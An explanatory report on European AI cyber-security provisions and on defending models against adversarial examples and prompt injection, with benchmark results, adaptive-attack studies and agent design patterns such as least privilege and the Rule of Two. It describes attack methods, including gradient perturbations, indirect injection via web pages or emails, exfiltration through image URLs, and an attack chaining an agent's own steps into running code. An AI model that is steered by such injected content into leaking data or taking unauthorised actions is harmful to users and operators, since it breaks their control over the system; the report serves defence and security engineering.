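# Designing AI systems to withstand attack, unexpected inputs and failure, and why unneeded functions raise risk

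## What the standards require, and the terms they use

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a body in which companies and public agencies write technical standards together. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and permissions through which people use it. The standard's thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and each has numbered provisions under it. The standard applies to systems that organisations intend to deploy and excludes those that academics build purely for research.

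Three provisions, all from the design phase, deal with how much strain a system can take and how much it is able to do.

### The three provisions

Provision 5.1.2-2 is the broadest. It requires Developers and System Operators, two roles that ETSI defines, to design and build AI systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure".

Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires developers to "manage the security risks associated with AI models that provide superfluous functionalities", meaning functions the system does not need. The requirement applies "where increased functionality leads to increased risk". ETSI's example is a multimodal model in a system that uses a single modality. A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, image or audio, and a multimodal model handles several.

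When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, provision 5.1.2-6 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that its permissions there "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". Security engineers use the term least privilege for giving a component only the permissions its task requires. For example, a chatbot that tells customers the location of their parcels needs permission to read orders but not to change them.

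ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" that make it err, but doesn't define an unexpected input, a system failure or a superfluous functionality. It also sets no numerical threshold for "withstand", such as a tolerable rate of successful attacks. The word probably means that attacks, unexpected inputs and failures should do no more harm than someone has assessed and accepted. It can hardly mean immunity, because provision 5.1.3-4 asks organisations to recognise that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after they apply controls.

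"Manage" is also weaker than "remove". A developer who assesses an unused image input and decides, with reasons, to keep it has arguably complied. The qualification about increased risk could mean either that extra functions always add risk or that the duty covers only those that do.

### From guidelines to European standard

Restricting what a system may do is the oldest of the three ideas. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from other countries. The guidelines advised providers to use least privilege to limit access to a system's functions, and to restrict the actions that AI components can trigger, such as amending files. They also advised adding fail-safes where necessary, so that a fault leads to a state that does little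 harm. The design chapter asked providers to consider what happens if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", which is its closest equivalent to the later duty to withstand attack, unexpected inputs and failure. The chapter had no separate rule on unneeded model functions.

The UK government based a draft code on this guidance and consulted on it from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The draft in its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* already contained the rule on permissions and an earlier version of the rule on functions, for models that provide "multiple functionality". It would also have required Developers to tell end-users about additional model functionality and let them opt out, a provision with no equivalent in the European standard.

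The UK government added the duty to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure only after its consultation, which drew 123 responses. Its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains that a few stakeholders had suggested the wording. It also reports that the government refocused the rule about functions on security risks and "superfluous functionalities". The draft rule covered a model with five functions, all in use, but under the final text the developer has to ask which of the five the system could do without.

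The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) followed on 31 January 2025. ETSI based a technical specification on it, TS 104 223, which ETSI (2025) announced on 23 April. National standards organisations then voted on a version with the higher status of a European standard, and ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025. The wording of all three provisions is the same in the European standard as in the UK code.

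| Duty | NCSC, November 2023 | UK government, draft of May 2024 | UK government, code of January 2025 | ETSI, EN 304 223 | Who bears it in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | No direct counterpart in the design chapter | None | 2.2 | 5.1.2-2 | Developers and System Operators |
| Manage the risk of unneeded functions | No direct counterpart in the design chapter | 3.1.3 | 3.1.2 | 5.1.3-1.2 | Developers |
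| Grant only the permissions required | Advice on least privilege and restricted actions | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5.1.2-6 | Developers and System Operators |

The UK government promised, on the web page for its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), to update the code to mirror the ETSI standard. In January 2026, the trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that it expected this to happen "soon". On 19 May 2026, the government's page still showed no revision since the original publication. The delay does not affect the three provisions, because they already match in both texts. The differences elsewhere seem small. For instance, ETSI's definition of a System Operator also covers whoever maintains a system after deployment.

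### What the standard obliges anyone to do

Neither the UK code nor ETSI's EN 304 223 is mandatory by itself. The UK code is explicitly voluntary, and it uses "shall" for what an organisation must do if it chooses to follow the code and "should" for recommendations. ETSI uses the two verbs in the same way, so an organisation that claims to meet EN 304 223 has to meet all three provisions.

The standard's deadlines apply to national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025. Its catalogue entry lists no related directive or regulation.

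Contracts and legislation can still make security requirements binding. Under provision 5.1.2-7, an organisation that works with an external provider should ensure that the provider also adheres to the standard, so a customer may demand compliance as a condition of sale. In Australia, under rules in force since March 2026, internet-connected consumer devices must meet security requirements based on a different ETSI standard, according to *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* in the trade publication IDM.

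### A support chatbot and a fraud classifier

The British government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write a companion guide, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. He works through scenarios of how organisations build and use AI, and stresses that they may meet the code's provisions in ways other than those in his examples.

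In one of the guide's scenarios, a small retailer runs a chatbot that helps customers choose products and track orders. The chatbot uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to continue text and follow instructions. The retailer does not own the model and reaches it through the provider's programming interface. In another scenario, a company sells access to an LLM that handles text, audio and images. Together, the two scenarios give the case ETSI had in mind, in which a support chatbot that needs only text runs on a model that can do more.

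To find an order, the model calls a tool, which is a function outside the model, such as reading a file or sending an email. An agent is a system whose model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Every tool adds to the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. The chatbot's attack surface includes the chat window, the order notes and web pages the model reads, the tools, and the image input if the retailer leaves it enabled.

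The guide's fraud detection scenario is much narrower. A mid-size software company takes an openly available classification model, trains it on additional data and hosts the result. The system uses only financial transaction data to look for patterns of fraud. It doesn't hold conversations or follow written instructions, so it has far fewer unneeded functions to remove. The duty to withstand attack still applies, because thieves have a strong incentive to learn which transactions it lets through.

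### Who is a Developer

ETSI defines a Developer as whoever is responsible for "creating or adapting an AI model and/or system", and a System Operator as whoever deploys or maintains one. One organisation can be both. The fraud detection company adapts a model and runs the system, so all three duties fall on it. The government added the words "or adapting" as a result of the consultation, to reflect the market in open-source models, where many firms modify what others have built.

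The chatbot case is less clear. The model's provider is clearly a Developer. The retailer is a System Operator because it deploys the chatbot, but the definition's wording also makes it a Developer because it created a system from someone else's model. A table in the UK code makes this slightly less certain, because it classes an organisation that "only uses third-party AI components" as a likely System Operator. That description fits a retailer that buys a finished chatbot and switches it on, but it fits poorly, if at all, when the retailer writes the instructions, connects the order database and designs the interface. Neither text specifies how much configuration counts as adaptation.

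Who counts as a Developer matters because only Developers bear the duty on superfluous functionalities, and whether a function is superfluous depends on the use. The provider sells image input to many customers, some of whom need it. Only the party that decides the chatbot will be text-only knows that it doesn't need image input. If the duty applied only to the provider, it would fall on an organisation that doesn't know whether the chatbot needs the function.

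Even an organisation that is only a System Operator must limit permissions to what the system requires. Under provision 5.1.3-1, it must also analyse threats and manage the security risks to its systems. The usual method is threat modelling, which means listing, during design, who could attack a system, by what route and with what effect. Developers must tell System Operators about any threat they cannot resolve, so that the operators can include it in their analysis.

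### Attack, accident and breakdown

Provision 5.1.2-2 names three dangers in one breath, and they differ in where the trouble comes from.

In an adversarial attack, an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. An attacker might make a stolen-card payment resemble an honest one to deceive the fraud classifier. The typical attack on the chatbot is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker doesn't have to use the chatbot. An attack is adaptive when the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence it faces.

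An unexpected input is one that the designers didn't plan for or that falls outside the model's training data. It doesn't have to come from an attacker. For example, a customer might write to a chatbot in a language nobody tested, or a classifier might receive a new kind of payment.

In a system failure, part of the system stops working or works incorrectly, even if the input is ordinary. For example, the provider's service goes down, the order database returns another customer's record, or an update loads an old version of the fraud model.

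Average error over normal traffic is the relevant measure for inputs that arrive by chance, but for attacks it is the worst error over everything the attacker can send. Suppose the classifier clears one fraudulent payment in a thousand, so that a thief who tries once has a 0.1% chance of success. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 63% for a thousand attempts. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each refusal, and a payment pattern that worked once may keep working until somebody notices.

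Protection against one danger may do little against another. A second server running the same model keeps a chatbot available when the first breaks, but a message that fools the first copy will probably fool the second. Tests with random odd inputs can show how a system handles accidents and still miss an input that an attacker would find.

Attacks, unexpected inputs and failures can overlap. An attacker can cause a failure by flooding a service with requests, and a failed filter can let an attack through. A customer who pastes in a web page with hidden instructions delivers an attack without meaning to. ETSI's category of adversarial attack includes data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious data in a training set, perhaps long before anyone uses the model.

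### Why learned behaviour makes this harder

All software faces attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, but in ordinary software a programmer has written down what should happen, and testers can compare the program with that intention. The NCSC guidelines describe machine learning as letting computers find patterns "without the rules having to be explicitly programmed by a human". Nobody wrote a rule for each payment the classifier will process or each sentence a customer might type. Developers can state goals and test the model on examples, but they have no complete specification of correct behaviour to check it against.

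When an attack on an AI model succeeds, there may be no faulty line of code to repair. If a web form accepts a malicious command, a programmer can often correct the code that let it in and block that whole class of commands. Training a model to refuse one malicious message changes its behaviour on that message and possibly on similar ones. The developer has to measure how far the change extends, and the new training may alter answers to unrelated questions.

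Unexpected inputs are harder to notice. A well-written program that expects a date rejects a word, but a classifier generally returns a score for any transaction in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. The score for such a transaction is little better than a guess, and it may look just like a reliable one.

Failures can also be hard to notice. A server crash is obvious, but if retrieval software fails and an LLM receives only half a document, it may still produce a fluent answer that the customer has no way to tell from a good one.

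AI systems differ from ordinary software only in degree, since large conventional programs also have gaps in their specifications that attackers exploit. But AI systems also contain a lot of conventional software, for which exact rules are still possible. The retailer cannot list every message that might persuade its model to promise a refund, but it can write a few lines of code outside the model that block any refund above £50 without a staff member's approval, and test those lines completely.

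## Making the model itself resist crafted inputs

A refund cap outside the model limits the damage after an attack succeeds, but developers can also try to make the model harder to fool. Researchers have worked on this since 2013, at first with image classifiers, where the mathematics is clearest.

### Why a small change can flip an answer

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the classifier mislabel it. The changes were usually too small for a person to see. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so an attacker can craft an input using one model and use it against another.

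Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a simple sum. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each value by at most *ε* can raise the score most by increasing the values with positive weights and decreasing those with negative ones. If there are *n* weights with an average size of *m*, the score moves by *ε* × *m* × *n*. Each change is tiny, but the total grows with the number of values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Neural networks aren't linear like this model, but the three researchers argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen. In their best-known example, a network labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small to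 see.

The attacker decides whether to raise or lower each input value by using the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as each value changes. Training uses much the same calculation to adjust the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can find the gradient with little computation.

A payment-fraud classifier may use only a few dozen input values, so tiny changes to them add up to less than in a model with many more inputs. But a thief can make noticeable changes, because nobody looks at most payments. The thief can choose the amount, the shop and the hour, though not the cardholder's past spending.

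### Training against the worst case

An obvious remedy is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated this adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

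*x* is an input, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's weights and *L* the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. The inner part looks for the change *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that increases the loss most. The outer part finds the weights that keep the average of these worst losses low. In practice, the training program moves the input in several small steps along the gradient of the loss, brings it back within *ε* of the original after each step, and then updates the weights using the result. With seven steps, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

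Madry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. A network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. Adversarial training lowered that figure to 87.3%, which made the classifier worse for honest users, and the network still got only 45.8% of pictures right under attack.

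Later work has narrowed both gaps. RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, tests defences against a standard set of strong attacks. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy under attack on the same task and 93.7% on unaltered pictures, largely by using bigger models and more synthetic training images. Amini and colleagues raised the record under attack to about 75% the same year. Their model still misclassified about one in four attacked pictures, while ordinary classifiers label unaltered ones almost perfectly. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling, roughly where people also begin to misread the altered pictures.

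The search for attacks has to happen during training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that training on a fixed set of attacks has repeatedly failed against new ones. Only methods that optimise attacks inside the training loop have given meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack they search for. A fraud team that retrains its classifier once a year on last year's thefts is using the weaker method of training on a fixed set.

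### A guarantee within a radius

A robustness score from testing can fall when somebody invents a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offered a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. Their method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and returns the classifier's most common answer.

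A small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote only slightly. Let *pA* be a lower bound on the probability of the leading answer, *pB* an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, with inverse Φ⁻¹. If the input moves by a distance *r*, the leader's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *r*/*σ*), and the runner-up's can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *r*/*σ*). The answer cannot change before these two values meet, which happens at the certified radius:

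*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

If *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, with colour values from 0 to 1, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326, so *R* is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. *R* is a straight-line distance over all the values together. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a change spread evenly over them can alter each by up to 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. That is about three quarters of one grey level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The attacker could instead concentrate the whole change in a couple of values and leave the rest alone.

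Adding more noise gives a larger certified radius but hides detail that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Certification is also slow, because they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate the probabilities. The result holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

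The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same within the radius. The answer may still be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover most of what a real attacker might do, such as rotating the picture, covering part of it or sending a different one. Distance is also hard to define for the fraud classifier. Adding random noise makes some sense for a payment amount but very little for a type of shop, and a difference in pounds can't be directly compared with a difference in hours. The developer would first have to work out which details of a payment a thief can change, and how much money or effort each change would take.

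### Teaching a language model whose instructions count

An attacker can send a language model such as the support chatbot any text, even if it doesn't resemble an honest message, so there is no small bound to defend. Besides prompt injection, the main type of attack is the jailbreak, in which the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer forbids.

Since developers can't limit the size of the change, some train the model to weigh instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which ranks the developer's instructions highest, then the user's, then text from tools or web pages. Some training examples put these levels in conflict, and the model learns to follow the higher one. In the retailer's case, a customer could ask about a parcel but could not cancel the rule against unauthorised refunds, and a sentence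 in an order note would have no authority.

SecAlign, by Chen and colleagues (2024), pursues the same goal by training the model on pairs of answers. Each training prompt contains a genuine task and a planted instruction. One answer does the task and the other obeys the planted instruction, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Chen and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, even when they were more sophisticated than those in training. A later version, MetaSecAlign, let through only 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle tasks such as email and banking.

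Instruction ranking seems to work better against direct attacks, which the user types, than against indirect ones, which arrive in text from elsewhere. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. The retailer's chatbot is exposed to both.

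### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use separate models to screen its inputs and outputs. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in early 2025. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about weapons, had a language model generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier can stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

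In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reduced both figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A classifier that needs little computation screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one, which reads the question and the answer together. This system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one-fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier of the same type. More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its developer's behalf, supported the claim that the system strongly protects against universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any forbidden question.

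Those results probably don't carry over to the retailer. Almost no honest user asks for anything resembling detailed instructions for a nerve agent, but a message that leads to a wrongful refund can look just like a legitimate request. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem when they attacked four detectors built to catch jailbreaks or prompt injections. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could not have flagged them without also blocking many honest ones. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

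### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tried to break twelve defences, including those detectors. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack not adapted to the defence.

The team gave the attacker knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing power. Every attack ran as a loop in which the attacker proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. The team used gradients, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), a search in which a language model rewrote promising candidates, and human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition.

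| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Wording of the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
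| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check on the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96% with no change to the model. Many of the attacks on training-based defences imitated messages of a higher rank, although the training was meant to teach models to tell ranks apart. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

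The attackers had advantages that many thieves lack. In the tests of detectors, for instance, their search had access to the detector's confidence score after each try. The researchers also tested whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. A defence that lengthens an attack from a minute to a week would count as broken, yet it might be very useful to a small retailer. The twelve defences were also not the strongest in commercial use, since they did not include Anthropic's classifiers. The study does show that blocking most of a fixed list of attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

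A public competition from the same year tested complete agents instead of individual defences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, and the UK government's AI Security Institute invited people to attack agents built on 22 leading models. The agents had tools and written policies in 44 simulated settings, and participants tried to make them break those policies. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts between 8 March and 6 April 2025, competing for prizes worth $171,800. An automated judge scored the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

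More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its policy on every type of target behaviour. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Most models failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 queries. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, so a retailer could not have solved the problem in 2025 by paying for a more capable one.

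### Injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The lowest rates have fallen considerably since 2025, but each rate depends on the number of attempts, the task and the attacker.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that repeated attacks keep failing on some tasks and succeed early on others.

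The task mattered even more for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Claude models then did so well on the benchmark from the 2025 competition that it stopped being informative, so Anthropic switched to a newer one. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and was developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, in mid-2026, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases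 within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, barely below its predecessor's 20.8%.

Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own comparisons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The choice of model is now one of the retailer's most important security decisions, which it was not in 2025.

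| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
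| Muse Spark (Meta) | Newer benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. The newer benchmark also replays recorded attacks, a practice Nasr and colleagues warned about. Recorded attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of single attempts. In a coding environment, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards, VentureBeat reports. The tasks differ as well as the attacks, but the tasks alone are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold gap.

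A starker case comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has a mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. He set up a web page so that the agent's own sensible-looking steps ended in running his code, without the page giving it a harmful order. Training a model to rank instructions offers little protection against this attack, because there is no planted instruction to rank.

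Live competitions avoid the problem of stale attacks. In a public challenge in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded successful attacks in 0.3% of attempts on the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% on the least resistant. Even the most resistant model would offer poor protection in a public chatbot that lets an attacker keep trying for hours.

### Whether prompt injection can ever be removed

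The case for pessimism rests on how language models work, so no single benchmark result can settle it. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, set out this case for the centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. SQL is a language for querying databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers block this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

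A language model does not separate data from instructions. It receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. Delimiters, detectors and instruction training are all attempts to add that separation to a technology built without it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

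He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a security term for a program that has special permissions and can be tricked into using them for somebody who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises organisations to treat injection as a risk that remains, distrust any product that claims to stop it, and put most of their effort into ordinary code that restricts what a fooled model can do. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

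The best reply is that a model can have a low failure rate even without a built-in boundary between instructions and data. It can learn to tell them apart well enough for practical purposes, as people do, even if nobody can prove that it always will. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. In another competition with human attackers, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found no successful attack for some combinations of model and target behaviour, whereas a year earlier attackers had succeeded against every model on every behaviour.

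There is also a reason to expect the improvement to last. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another, and explains how the company uses it to make its other models more robust. This is much closer to Madry's min-max problem than training on old attacks is, because the attacker keeps improving during training. OpenAI reports that it wanted a stronger attacker because its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. But adversarial training on images protected only against the kinds of attack used in training, and Rehberger's success suggests that new kinds still turn up.

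The two positions are closer than they sound. David C's claim is about complete removal, so a rate of 2% within 15 attempts doesn't contradict it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But the falling rates do change which uses are reasonable. A retailer could accept such a rate in a chatbot that, when fooled, can do no worse than recommend the wrong product. The same rate would be harder to accept if the chatbot could issue refunds on its own, because a thief could keep trying until an attempt worked.

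## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Because some attacks will probably succeed, the retailer also has to decide what a fooled model can do. Security engineers practise defence in depth, adding layers of protection because any one may fail. Sotiropoulos lists prompt injection and "excessive agency", a system's ability to take actions beyond its intended scope, among the common threats to AI systems. The two are worse together because a successful injection can use whatever abilities the system has.

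Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that careful design may keep a system secure even when its model is vulnerable. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. This is a much stronger aim than making attacks succeed less often, but it also makes the agent less useful.

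### The confused deputy

A customer can turn the retailer's chatbot into the confused deputy that David C of the NCSC described. Suppose the chatbot's account can read every order, because any customer may ask about one. A customer who can't access the database directly gets the model to look up a neighbour's order. The database checks only the chatbot's credentials, which are valid, so the customer gets the neighbour's address without stealing a password.

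OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about credentials. A valid credential may give access to a system, but it doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts. The retailer can do this with ordinary software. When a customer logs in, the software attaches that customer's identity to every database query in the session, so the database returns only that customer's orders, even if the model requests the neighbour's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest such a restriction for a furniture shop's chatbot.

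Checking identity doesn't help when an agent working for the right person reads a stranger's text. If a manager asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, the assistant rightly has access to every email, and any of them may contain a stranger's instructions. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced all the attacks they covered on agents' tool use to one cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is the party an agent acts for, so the term seems to describe much the same problem. Chu classified the papers without a second person checking the results.

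### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection, explains that an injection can steal data when an agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to inject instructions, or no way to get the data out.

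Developers can easily overlook a way for a manipulated agent to send out stolen data. Even if the agent has no email tool, a request to load an image can carry the data in the image's web address, and so can a link that the user clicks.

Willison listed 14 products and features in which he had seen this kind of attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left the system. That stops the theft, but the model is still as easy to fool, so a customer who connects another tool may open a new route. A single tool can meet all three conditions. GitHub's connector for AI agents, for example, could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

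The retailer's chatbot meets all three conditions if it can read orders, receive messages from strangers and send email. But the conditions cover only data theft. They don't cover a customer talking the chatbot into an unjustified refund, which requires no private data.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's conditions, also covers harmful actions. It names three properties:

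- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three in a session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act on its own, and Meta asks for human approval or another reliable check.

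The retailer could give up any one of the three. Without A, the chatbot would accept messages only from people the retailer trusts, which is impossible for a public service. Without B, it could recommend products but not track orders. To restrict C, the retailer could let the chatbot look up orders and answer the logged-in customer, but require staff to approve each refund and each email to anyone else. Restricting C probably suits a small shop best. Meta also allows the configuration to change during a session. For example, an agent could search the web first and gain access to internal systems only after software has permanently switched off its outside communication.

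The main weakness is human approval. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that it "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant reviewer may miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that reads untrusted text and sends messages can produce spam, even without access to private data, and one that cannot act can still give a customer false information. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover these cases and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

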